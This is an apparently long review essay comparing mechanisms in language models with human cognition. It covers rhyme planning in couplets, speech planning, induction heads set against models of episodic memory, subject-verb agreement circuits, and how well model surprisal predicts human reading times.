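Planning a whole line seems to be harder. Given a first line, the larger Qwen-3 models found a perfect rhyme a little more than half the time. According to Hanna and Ameisen's graphs, the models wrote most of the second line with little planning. As that line neared its end, features that signal an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads retrieved the sound there, such as the "-ayed" of "stayed".

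Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, and had the steered model complete both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered lines did not seem to lead up to that rhyme any better. There were a few exceptions over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that sometimes became active just before the phrase "in the night".

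Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature for a later word as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and stopped the later word from appearing. No feature in the couplet met all three conditions, and the features for "habit" had an effect only immediately before the model wrote that word.

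The same model did pass the test on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which meant writing the index "1" near the end of the command. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. On other, similar problems the model improvised, so evidence of planning in one task doesn't show that a model plans in another.

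Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for the planning site that Lindsey and colleagues had found at the line break. At the line break after the third line of a four-line poem, Jacopin added a feature for a new ending word, then let the model write the last line. In one set of 720 runs with Gemma 2 2B, the added word appeared at the start of the new line 703 times. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the added word and keeps the poem's original rhyme. The intervention was strong, but its effect lasted only one word.

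Jacopin also ran a patching test that did not depend on finding the right features. Two versions of a poem differed only in the last word of the third line, so they needed different rhymes. Jacopin copied all the activity at the line break, in every layer, from one version to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough to be tested, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

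### Where models keep the rhyme

In most models, the line break may be the wrong place to look for a planned rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the line break with the last word of the first line in 14 models from three families. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied the model's activity at one of the two positions from one line to the other. The table gives the share of second lines that then rhymed with the line the activity was copied from.

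| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. About halfway through its layers, attention heads move information about the rhyme there from the last word. Patching just five of these heads switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, close to the 63% switched by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures are rough because the researchers used only five pairs of first lines.

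Probe results were misleading for the other models. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but patching that activity had almost no effect. The models instead took the rhyme from the last word before the break.

Patching the last word does not by itself show that a model plans. Replacing the activity at "doom" with the activity at "dread" may make the model treat the first line as ending in "dread". Even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would then choose a different one. The Haiku result is stronger because the features at the line break stood for particular words the model had not yet written. In Gemma-3-27B, the activity at the line break may represent only a sound to match.

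Maar and colleagues have better evidence that the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the same model to supply the missing final word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". If a model had planned the line around its rhyme, it should complete the fragment with that rhyme more often than it would complete fragments from other couplets with it. All 23 models did this. Models recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

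### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found backward planning in couplets where Hanna and Ameisen mostly did not, although both groups tested Qwen-3 models. The design of the tests may explain much of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it filled in the last word, and the steering may have been strong enough to hide any influence from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest the rhyme.

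A line can also pass Maar and colleagues' test if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, they traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which mattered mainly towards the end of the line. That would fit the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found before "in the night". Choosing "rabbit" before writing the first word of the line requires planning much further ahead.

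Some of the disagreement comes from differences in tools. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. Jacopin could not do this with the available transcoders and instead selected features by the words they promote. This method tends to find features that make a model write a word immediately, which could explain why "around" appeared at the start of the line. That tendency can't explain the patching result, which did not involve features.

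Model size also affects planning. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, as did Maar and colleagues, and all the models that Jacopin tested are small. But size alone is not enough, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and made almost no use of the line break. Training probably matters too, since Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions rhymed and planned better than the versions without this training.

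Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason planning develops late. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone has already written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict the noun. Poor planning causes one bad prediction but doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. Reinforcement learning in which a model continues from its own words may reward planning more.

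### How poets find rhymes

Edgar Allan Poe gave the best-known description of a poet working backwards. In an 1846 essay about "The Raven", he claimed to have chosen the refrain "Nevermore" partly for its sound, and only then to have looked for a story in which someone would keep repeating it. He also claimed to have written the climactic stanza first. If this is true, he planned a whole poem backwards. But he wrote the essay after the poem had become famous, and many critics doubt his account. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments with shoppers are another reason to be cautious about explanations that people construct afterwards.

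Brain scans have not shown how people plan rhymes either. In a 2012 study, Siyuan Liu and colleagues scanned 12 freestyle rappers while they improvised and while they performed memorised lyrics. Improvising involved more activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex and less at its sides. The scans could not show whether a rapper had chosen the rhyme at the start of a line or just before saying it.

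Researchers could easily adapt the fill-in test of Maar and colleagues by taking couplets by human poets, removing the first line and the last word, and asking readers to guess the ending. If readers guessed better than chance, that would show that the line leads up to its rhyme, but not that the poet chose the rhyme first. Unlike a model that writes a couplet in a single attempt, a poet can write a line, find no rhyme for it and start again, and the finished poem may show no trace of this.

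### How far ahead speakers prepare

Psychologists know much more about how people produce speech than about how they write, and speech allows less revision. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* describes an influential account by Merrill Garrett and Willem Levelt, in which a speaker decides what to say, puts it into words, and then articulates it. Putting it into words involves grammatical encoding, which is finding the words and arranging them in a sentence, followed by phonological encoding, which is retrieving their sounds. To say "The tailor is cutting the dress", a person would form an idea of the event, choose "tailor" as the subject and "dress" as the object, and then prepare the sounds of each word.

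To speak fluently, people must go through these stages for later words while they are still saying earlier ones. According to *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, people need about 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word and begin its first syllable, while Dutch speakers produce 4.23 syllables per second in conversation. A speaker therefore says about two and a half syllables in the time it takes to prepare one word. People are unlikely to prepare whole sentences in advance, though. As *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases* explains, that would cause long pauses and overload memory.

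How far ahead people plan their speech seems to depend on whether they are planning meaning, wording or sounds. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, notes that researchers commonly assume people plan what they mean further ahead than how they will word it, although it is unclear how much of the meaning they settle first. Estimates range from one word to a whole phrase for wording, and from a single speech sound to a phrase spoken as one unit for sounds. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* suggests that there may be no fixed unit of planning.

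A 2002 experiment by Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets shows why the estimates vary. They asked people to add numbers and give the result in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". When the sum was hard, people waited longer before starting but then spoke as quickly as they did with easy sums. They had apparently worked out the answer before saying "The", rather than preparing only the next word or two. When the researchers set a deadline, hard sums still delayed the start but also slowed the speech itself, so people were doing some of the calculation while speaking. How far ahead people plan therefore depends partly on their strategy.

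A transformer can't pause before a hard word as a speaker can. If Qwen-3 has not selected a noun when it reaches the article, it still has to output a word, and the smallest models default to "a". *Planning and production of grammatical and lexical verbs in multi-word messages* mentions the possibility that speakers also repeat a small word such as "the" to gain time.

### When the article changes with the noun

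Slips of the tongue provide the closest human match to the "an accountant" test. The linguist Victoria Fromkin, who collected thousands of slips, described a speaker who meant to say "an aunt's money" but said "a money's aunt". The nouns changed places, and the article changed from "an" to "a". The speaker must have chosen the article's form after the nouns changed places, to suit the upcoming noun.

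The slip resembles the experiment in which Maar and colleagues steered a model from one noun to another. In both cases, a different noun replaces the expected one, and the article before it changes to fit. The two cases therefore share more than a goal word, because the coming noun also controls an earlier word. But that earlier word is only one word away, and any system that writes correct English has to match the article to the next word somehow.

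People and models may take different steps between planning a noun and choosing its article. In Garrett's account, a speaker chooses between "a" and "an" while preparing the sounds, so the choice depends on the sound of the next word, not its meaning. In Qwen-3, features for "accountant" activate features for the article, but Hanna and Ameisen did not show whether they do so directly or through a representation of the noun's first sound. Phrases with adjectives could help to settle this. English requires "a good accountant", so a model that linked "accountant" directly to "an" would need some way to override that link when "good" comes first.

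Slips also suggest that people plan words further ahead than sounds. Words that swap places usually belong to the same class, such as nouns, and often come from different phrases. Sounds that swap places, as in "a meeting arathon" for "an eating marathon", usually come from neighbouring words. Garrett took this as evidence that speakers arrange words in one step and sounds in another. The studies of planning in models did not test for this division, and finding it would be stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than finding another goal word.

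In the rabbit couplet, Haiku starts with a sound, uses it to find "rabbit", and then finds a comparison that can lead to that word. Speakers normally work in almost the reverse order, starting with something they want to say and getting to the sounds last. A poet looking for a rhyme presumably also has to start from the sound, so Haiku's method may be closer to writing verse than to speaking, but no experiments on poets are detailed enough to test this.

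## Retrieving what came earlier: induction heads and episodic memory

Language models constantly retrieve things from earlier in a text, such as the rhyme sound needed to finish a couplet. The best-understood component that does this is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it a more likely prediction. Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that induction heads work much like a leading psychological model of how people recall lists.

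### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains four random words, A B C D, and A appears again later. Nothing in the model's training suggests that B follows A, so the model has to use the earlier text to predict B. An induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's score as the next word. Once the model has written B, the same head can find C, and so the model can repeat the whole sequence.

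The head can't do this alone, because its query at the second A has to match the key at B, but B's identity doesn't match A. An earlier head has to add the missing information, and researchers have found two ways this happens in small transformers.

First, a "previous token" head copies each token's identity to the next position, so when token B follows token A, the residual stream at B also contains A's identity. When A appears again, the induction head matches it with this stored identity and copies B.

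In the second, a "duplicate token" head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, say position 1, into the current stream. The induction head then attends to the token at position 2, which is B.

Both ways produce the same output. Related heads do a similar kind of copying with abstract roles or whole concepts.

### How people recall a list

Episodic memory is memory for particular experiences, including what happened and when. Remembering yesterday's breakfast relies on episodic memory, unlike knowing that Austin is the capital of Texas. Psychologists often study episodic memory with free recall, in which people see a list of words and then recall them in any order.

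People who can recall a list in any order show two regularities. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another they studied at about the same time (temporal contiguity), and they move forward in the list more often than backward (forward asymmetry). Someone who has just recalled C from the list A B C D E is most likely to recall D next, less likely to recall B, and less likely still to recall E. Psychologists plot these probabilities against lag, the distance in the list from the last recalled word, so D is at lag +1 and B at −1. The probability falls gradually as the lag grows in either direction.

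### A context that drifts

The context maintenance and retrieval model explains both regularities. It assumes that people store each word together with a temporal context, a record of recent experience that changes a little with every word:

tᵢ = ρ·tᵢ₋₁ + β·cᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, and cᵢ is what the word itself contributes. β sets how strongly each new word changes the context, and ρ keeps the context vector at a constant length.

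In the simplest version, each word contributes only itself. If β is 0.7, ρ is about 0.71. When a person studies D in the list A B C D, the context contains C with a weight of 0.70, B with 0.50 and A with 0.36, and the person stores D with this mixture. Recalling B puts B back into the current context. B has a weight of 0.70 in the context stored with C and 0.50 in the one stored with D, so C is the most likely next word. The context stored with A doesn't contain B, because B came later.

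This explains the forward bias. In the full model, recalling B also restores the context in which the person studied it. That context resembles the contexts of B's neighbours on both sides, which would explain why people sometimes go backwards. When β is 1 and nothing else is restored, each context holds only the last word, and the model recalls the list in order.

Ji-An and colleagues match the parts of this model to those of a transformer with a duplicate token head:

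| Memory model | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Current word | Identity of the current token |
| Temporal context | Position information in the residual stream |
| Memory that retrieves a word's earlier context | Duplicate token head |
| Adding the retrieved context to the current one | Adding the head's output to the residual stream |
| Memory that retrieves a word from a context | Induction head |
| Scoring the words for recall | Scoring the tokens for output |

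The second row is the weakest match. The memory model builds its context one word at a time, so the context carries a fading history, which a transformer's position information doesn't need. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models might build something similar in the residual stream, but they did not test this.

### Fitting attention heads to the memory model

Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a random sequence twice and measured each head's average attention score at every lag. They adjusted four parameters of the memory model to match each head's curve. For the strongest induction heads in 12 models, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12. A bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters had an error of about 1.0, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the memory model's better fit.

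Heads that fitted well were most common in the middle and later layers of GPT-2, the Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. In copies of the Pythia models saved during training, the fitted values of β rose early, while the models were rapidly getting better at predicting repeated sequences, and reached a range similar to that found in people.

To see whether these heads matter in ordinary text, Ji-An and colleagues measured how much a model gains from extra context, meaning how much better it predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In most models, this gain shrank more when the researchers switched off the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model than when they switched off random ones. They note that this doesn't show that the human-like pattern itself is useful, since the same heads may have other properties that matter.

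The human-like curves also describe attention scores before softmax. Softmax exaggerates differences, so a position that scores 3 points higher gets about 20 times as much attention. A head can therefore have a gradual curve of scores and still copy almost entirely from one position.

### When people and models read the same text twice

A transformer keeps the stored activity for every token in its context unchanged, while human memory fades. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, tested whether this difference affects how people and models predict repeated text. They showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories, one word every 0.4 seconds, and repeated each passage one to three times. About every 13 words, participants saw the last ten words and guessed the next one.

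On the first reading of one passage, people and GPT-2 largely predicted the same words correctly, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second reading and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, but GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single reading. Attention typical of induction heads appeared sharply in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers and continued in all the later ones.

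The researchers then tried to make GPT-2 forget more like a person. They added a term to the attention scores that depended on the distance k to the earlier word:

bias = α·k^(−c)

Human memory decays in roughly this way. The researchers fitted α and c for each head in one layer, using human guesses on one passage, and tested the result on the other passages. When they changed layer 6, the model's correlation with human guesses rose by about 0.2 on repeated readings and fell by only 0.03 on first readings. But the model became much worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty, rose by more than 40%. Changing layer 9 was a better compromise and raised perplexity by about 15%.

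The change also helped a little in layers before the induction heads, so these heads may not be the only cause of the divergence. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, reached a similar conclusion about reading times. In three of four human reading datasets, models predicted reading times best around the point in training when induction heads and other specialised heads formed, and then got worse. Switching off single heads gave mixed results. Training that discouraged the heads from forming reduced the decline, which suggests that the heads change what the model learns afterwards.

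*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers with a fading memory learned language better but predicted human reading times less well, so such a memory does not always make a model more human-like.

### Exact storage and unreliable retrieval

Recent models still do better than people at simple recall. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list reported. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory usually made little difference.

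Even when the researchers got models to forget, the models made different errors from people. Among people's wrong answers, 55% had the right number of digits, compared with 87% for models that had been told about human memory limits. These models tended to reproduce the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models instead limited to four brief notes often cut the list short.

Models fail badly at another kind of memory task. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a test in which a label repeatedly receives a new value and the model has to give the latest one. The answer appears just before the question, yet accuracy falls steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of outdated values. Most wrong answers are old values of the same label.

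Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt newer ones. It affects people too, but according to *Unable to Forget* (2025), their performance usually levels off, perhaps because they actively detach outdated information. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared it with retroactive interference, in which newer memories disrupt older ones. Proactive interference was stronger in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual result when people learn pairs of items.

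The two systems therefore forget for different reasons. A transformer still has the right value in its context but retrieves the wrong one. Induction heads may contribute to this, since every earlier copy of the label matches the current one and the head needs more information to pick the most recent one.

### Contiguity, primacy and recency

If induction heads give models human-like recall, the contiguity curve should also appear in the models' output. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. They measured the probability that each word in the list would come next, averaged over 5,000 random orders.

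The curves for the instruction-trained versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma peaked sharply at lag +1, with almost none of the gradual fall on either side that people show. Llama's curve was nearly flat. In Mistral, removing 100 induction heads cut the probability at lag +1 from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to about 7%.

The researchers also had models copy lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. Llama normally gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when 50 of its induction heads were removed, but only to 90% when 50 random heads were removed. Induction heads are important for reciting a list in order, but people in free recall follow the list's order more loosely.

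The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody had told the models that order didn't matter. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on free recall, with the target words in random order. These models still tended to start at the beginning of the list and move forwards.

People recall the beginning of a list (primacy) and the end (recency) better than the middle. Language models' accuracy often follows the same U-shaped curve when they search for information in a long text. Salvatore and colleagues produced this curve in GPT-2 by training the model both to recall whole lists and to recall only the last few items. The second task directly accounts for recency, but the first treats every position equally, so primacy must have another cause.

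They traced primacy partly to the fact that each token in the transformer can attend only to earlier ones, which makes the first tokens available at every later step. A network that could attend in both directions showed no primacy. Many heads also direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and disrupting this "attention sink" removed primacy without affecting recall of recent items. Psychologists often explain human primacy differently, by deeper processing of the first few items.

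Models without attention heads show these effects as well, so these curves alone are not enough to identify the mechanism behind them. One such model is Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a running summary. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) attributes its recency effect to the decay of this summary and its primacy effect to a set of channels that respond to early input. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) found the preference for the next word in Mamba too.

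### Remembering which event came first

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for something like a temporal context. The researchers recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past month, showed them two 50-word passages, and asked which came first in the book. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered the same questions with the whole novel in their context window.

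People and models were both near chance for passages close together and better for those far apart. Any system that represents position imprecisely would show this distance effect, as with numbers. But the researchers also found one attention head in each model that stored a simple code for how far into the text a passage was, and retrieved that code when the passage appeared again in the question.

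Removing this code from the head's output during the question reduced accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, no other head had this effect, and strengthening the code by a factor of 1.75 improved accuracy by up to 9%. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models were not working out the order from the plot.

Human readers may well use the plot to judge order. Psychologists disagree about whether people rely on a sense of time or on how events follow from one another, and it would be impractical to test this by asking people to read a shuffled novel. The models also had the exact text, whereas the readers had only their memory of it. Pink and colleagues found a mechanism that people could be using, but their experiment doesn't show that people use it.

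### What a good fit can show

The memory model fits induction heads well partly because it is flexible. Depending on its parameters, it can recall a list in perfect order or jump around as people do. It also fits some duplicate token heads, whose attention peaks at the earlier copy of the current word rather than at the word after it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of which steps a head carries out.

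Another problem is that heads that depend on a previous token head could produce the same attention curve as those that depend on a duplicate token head, although only the second kind matches the memory model step by step. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't know whether the model describes the mechanism in larger transformers. Activation patching could help settle this. Changing the record of the previous token at B should disrupt retrieval if the head relies on that record. If it relies on a retrieved position instead, changing that position at the second A should redirect the head to another word.

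One experiment in *Beyond Semantics* suggests that models use more than the current word as a cue. The researchers hid five three-word sequences in a long list of random words. The sequences shared a second word but had different first and third words, as in B A H and C A F. When the prompt ended with "C A", most of the transformers gave F the highest probability of the five endings, with smaller peaks for the others. Removing induction heads often made the endings harder to tell apart.

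An induction head that matched only A could not have chosen between them. A drifting context would explain the result, because C is still part of the context when A appears. A head that matches pairs of adjacent words would explain it too. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting more words between C and A. The influence of C should then fade gradually if the context drifts, but disappear at once if the head matches adjacent pairs.

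## Keeping track of grammar across a sentence

An induction head finds a word by matching it to an earlier copy. Grammar often requires a word that has no such match. In "The length of the forewings is", the verb has to agree with "length", although "forewings" is closer. Linguists call this link between separated words a long-distance dependency. "Forewings" is an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and could be mistaken for the subject.

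A nested dependency begins and ends inside another one. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the subject "father" and its verb "watches" both lie between the subject "boys" and its verb "know".

A system could get most verbs right by agreeing with the nearest noun, because in most English sentences that noun is the subject. Sentences with attractors test whether it does this or tracks the sentence's structure. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) describes an early network that chose correctly between singular and plural more than 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time with four attractors. Later networks, trained only to predict the next word, did almost as well on nonsense such as "the colorless green ideas near the duck", where meaning doesn't help. They also took shortcuts, such as giving too much weight to the first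 noun. People make agreement mistakes too, especially when the attractor and the subject differ in number.

### Two number units and a syntax unit

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked inside one of these networks. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In an LSTM, the type they studied, gates control what each unit remembers:

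Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

Here Cₜ is the unit's content after word t, and C̃ₜ is the new information it could store about that word. The input gate i sets how much of the new information enters, and the forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays. To keep track of the fact that the subject is singular in "The boy near the cars greets", a unit should let information in at "boy", then keep i near 0 and f near 1 until the verb.

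The researchers switched off each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two of these changes consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when the attractor and subject differed in number. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The first unit stores plural subjects and the second singular ones, and their gates behaved much as described above. Neither unit mattered for simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", where the network could rely on other units, including ten that store the number of the most recent noun.

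Another unit, 1150, seems to control when the number units store and release information. Its activity stayed high from the subject to its verb, even across other nouns and verbs, and then dropped sharply. Its unusually strong connections to the number units keep their forget gates open and their input gates closed, which protects the stored number. The evidence for this role is weaker, because switching off unit 1150 alone had no comparable effect. Accuracy fell when the researchers switched off the group of units, including 1150, that carried the most information about sentence structure.

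### A prediction about people

This circuit can carry only one subject's number over a long distance. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* that it must therefore fail on some nested sentences, such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". When the network reads "girl", its long-range units are already storing the number of "son". The short-range units can store the number of "girl", but the number of "fathers" replaces it before the network reaches "loves".

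Shorter nested sentences, such as "The son that the boy observes avoids", should be easier because no noun separates "boy" from "observes". The network should also handle sentences in which one dependency ends before the next begins, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", because the long-range units are free again by the time it reaches "friend".

The researchers tested this in Italian. They first confirmed that 20 Italian networks had developed similarly sparse mechanisms. Then they had 61 Italian-speaking students read 540 sentences each, one word every half second, and press a key when they noticed an error. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers. The researchers counted how often the students failed to notice the wrong verbs. The table compares the results for sentences whose two subjects differed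 in number.

| | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| One dependency after the other | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Nested, outer verb | Better than chance | Fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Nested, inner verb close to its subject | More errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, inner verb far from its subject | Worse than chance | More errors than on the outer verb, but slightly better than chance |

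The network did worse than chance because it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject.

People had more trouble with the inner verb, as the circuit predicted. This is surprising because the outer subject and verb are always further apart, so the outer verb should be harder if memory simply faded with distance. But a second prediction failed. Moving the inner verb away from its subject should have made it much harder, but the increase in errors was not statistically significant. This prediction depended more directly on the sparse mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show that people have one. An existing theory of memory retrieval also predicts that people need longer to process the inner verb.

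Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network and people may differ only in degree. The network can handle one long-range dependency at a time, whereas people may be able to handle two but not three. People also had the advantage of practising before each session and receiving feedback after every sentence, but they still only narrowly beat chance on the hardest verbs (p = 0.028).

The method may be more valuable than this particular result. Researchers usually start with a theory of human thought and look for it in a model. Here they started with a circuit, worked out which sentences it had to fail on, and tested people on them. The failed prediction is also useful because it suggests that people have some way of holding a second number that the network lacks. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) similarly defend language models as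 a source of hypotheses about the brain, even if the two turn out to work differently.

### Nested sentences in transformers

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English versions of the nested sentences. The largest was almost perfect on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", pushed all four models below chance on the inner verb, "holds".

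GPT-2's errors resemble the LSTM's but probably have a different cause. A transformer keeps every earlier word available, so storing "keys" doesn't leave less room for "man". GPT-2 fell below chance only when a singular noun stood between two plurals, whereas an English LSTM also failed when a plural noun stood between two singulars. If limited storage were the cause, both cases should be hard. GPT-2 may partly be defaulting to plural verb forms, which are more common in English text.

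The failure does not seem to be a general limit of transformers. When Andrew Lampinen later gave larger models a short prompt with example sentences, the models outperformed the people in the Italian experiment.

Samuel Marks and colleagues traced a circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small transformer, that handles agreement between a subject and verb separated by a clause. Some of its features respond to the subject's number, some respond to the start of the clause, and some make singular or plural verbs more likely. The LSTM's number units and syntax unit divide the task in a similar way, but the transformer uses many more components.

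### Why larger models predicted reading times less well

Most research on human sentence processing measures reading times instead of agreement errors. To compare these with a language model, researchers usually calculate how unexpected the model finds each word:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly.

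For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the reverse in 13 GPT-Neo and OPT models. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names in particular, probably because they had memorised more of their training text. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse.

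*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where he was born. An English-speaking child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, while developers train models such as Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion.

Larger models may still resemble people in their inner layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) converted the activity at each layer of 21 models into a prediction of the next word. For one set of stories that people read at their own pace, predictions from layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the models improved estimates of reading time more than three times as much as predictions from the last fifth. The best inner layers of large models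 did at least as well as small models. The last layers did best on a slower task in which people chose between two possible next words. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports a related finding from earlier work, that shallow layers fit ordinary reading better and deeper layers fit grammatically difficult sentences better.

The original finding therefore still holds for a model's final predictions, but not for the model as a whole. One weakness of the newer result is that the researchers picked the best layer using the same data on which they measured the fit, which gives a model with more layers more chances to match the human data by luck.

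Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, avoided this problem by testing on data they had held back. They asked whether the depth at which a model settles on a prediction could serve as a substitute for reaction time, which transformers lack. Their measure is

D = Σ vᵢ · |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal at layer i, and vᵢ is the depth of that step, from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. Suppose a word's surprisal falls by 8 bits in a four-layer model. D is 0.19 if it falls by 6 bits at the first layer and 2 at the second, and 0.81 if it falls by 2 at the third and 6 at the fourth.

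Across eight sets of reading data and ten models, people spent longer on words with a high D than on equally surprising words with a low D. The effect was small and varied between datasets. When the researchers treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, they could not distinguish the average improvement in predicting reading times from zero. But in seven of the eight datasets, D predicted reading times better than a version calculated from shuffled layers.

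### Competing nouns in memory

Oh and Linzen argue that models' short-term memory is also too good for them to read like people. According to cue-based retrieval, an influential theory of human reading, a verb provides cues about the subject it needs, and readers compare these cues with all the words in memory at once. Similar words compete, which psychologists call similarity-based interference.

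*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes evidence from the psychologist Julie Van Dyke. People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". "Warehouse" is a subject only in the first version, so it matches one of the cues for finding the subject of "was complaining".

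Attention heads retrieve words in a similar way. The query plays the part of the cues, and the head compares it with the keys of all the earlier words at once. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) connects both to an older principle in psychology, that people remember something better when the cues overlap with what they originally stored. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis proposed measuring interference by how widely a head spreads its attention:

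entropy = −Σ a · log₂ a

where each a is one word's share of the attention. If "resident" gets 90% and "warehouse" 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If they get half each, it is 1 bit.

Interference affects a whole model much less than it affects a person, perhaps because the model's many heads can retrieve different words in parallel. Oh and Linzen report that transformers are much less likely than people to accept "The keys on the table is rusty". The models' probabilities also don't predict how much people slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Models therefore resemble people in single acts of retrieval, but not as complete systems.

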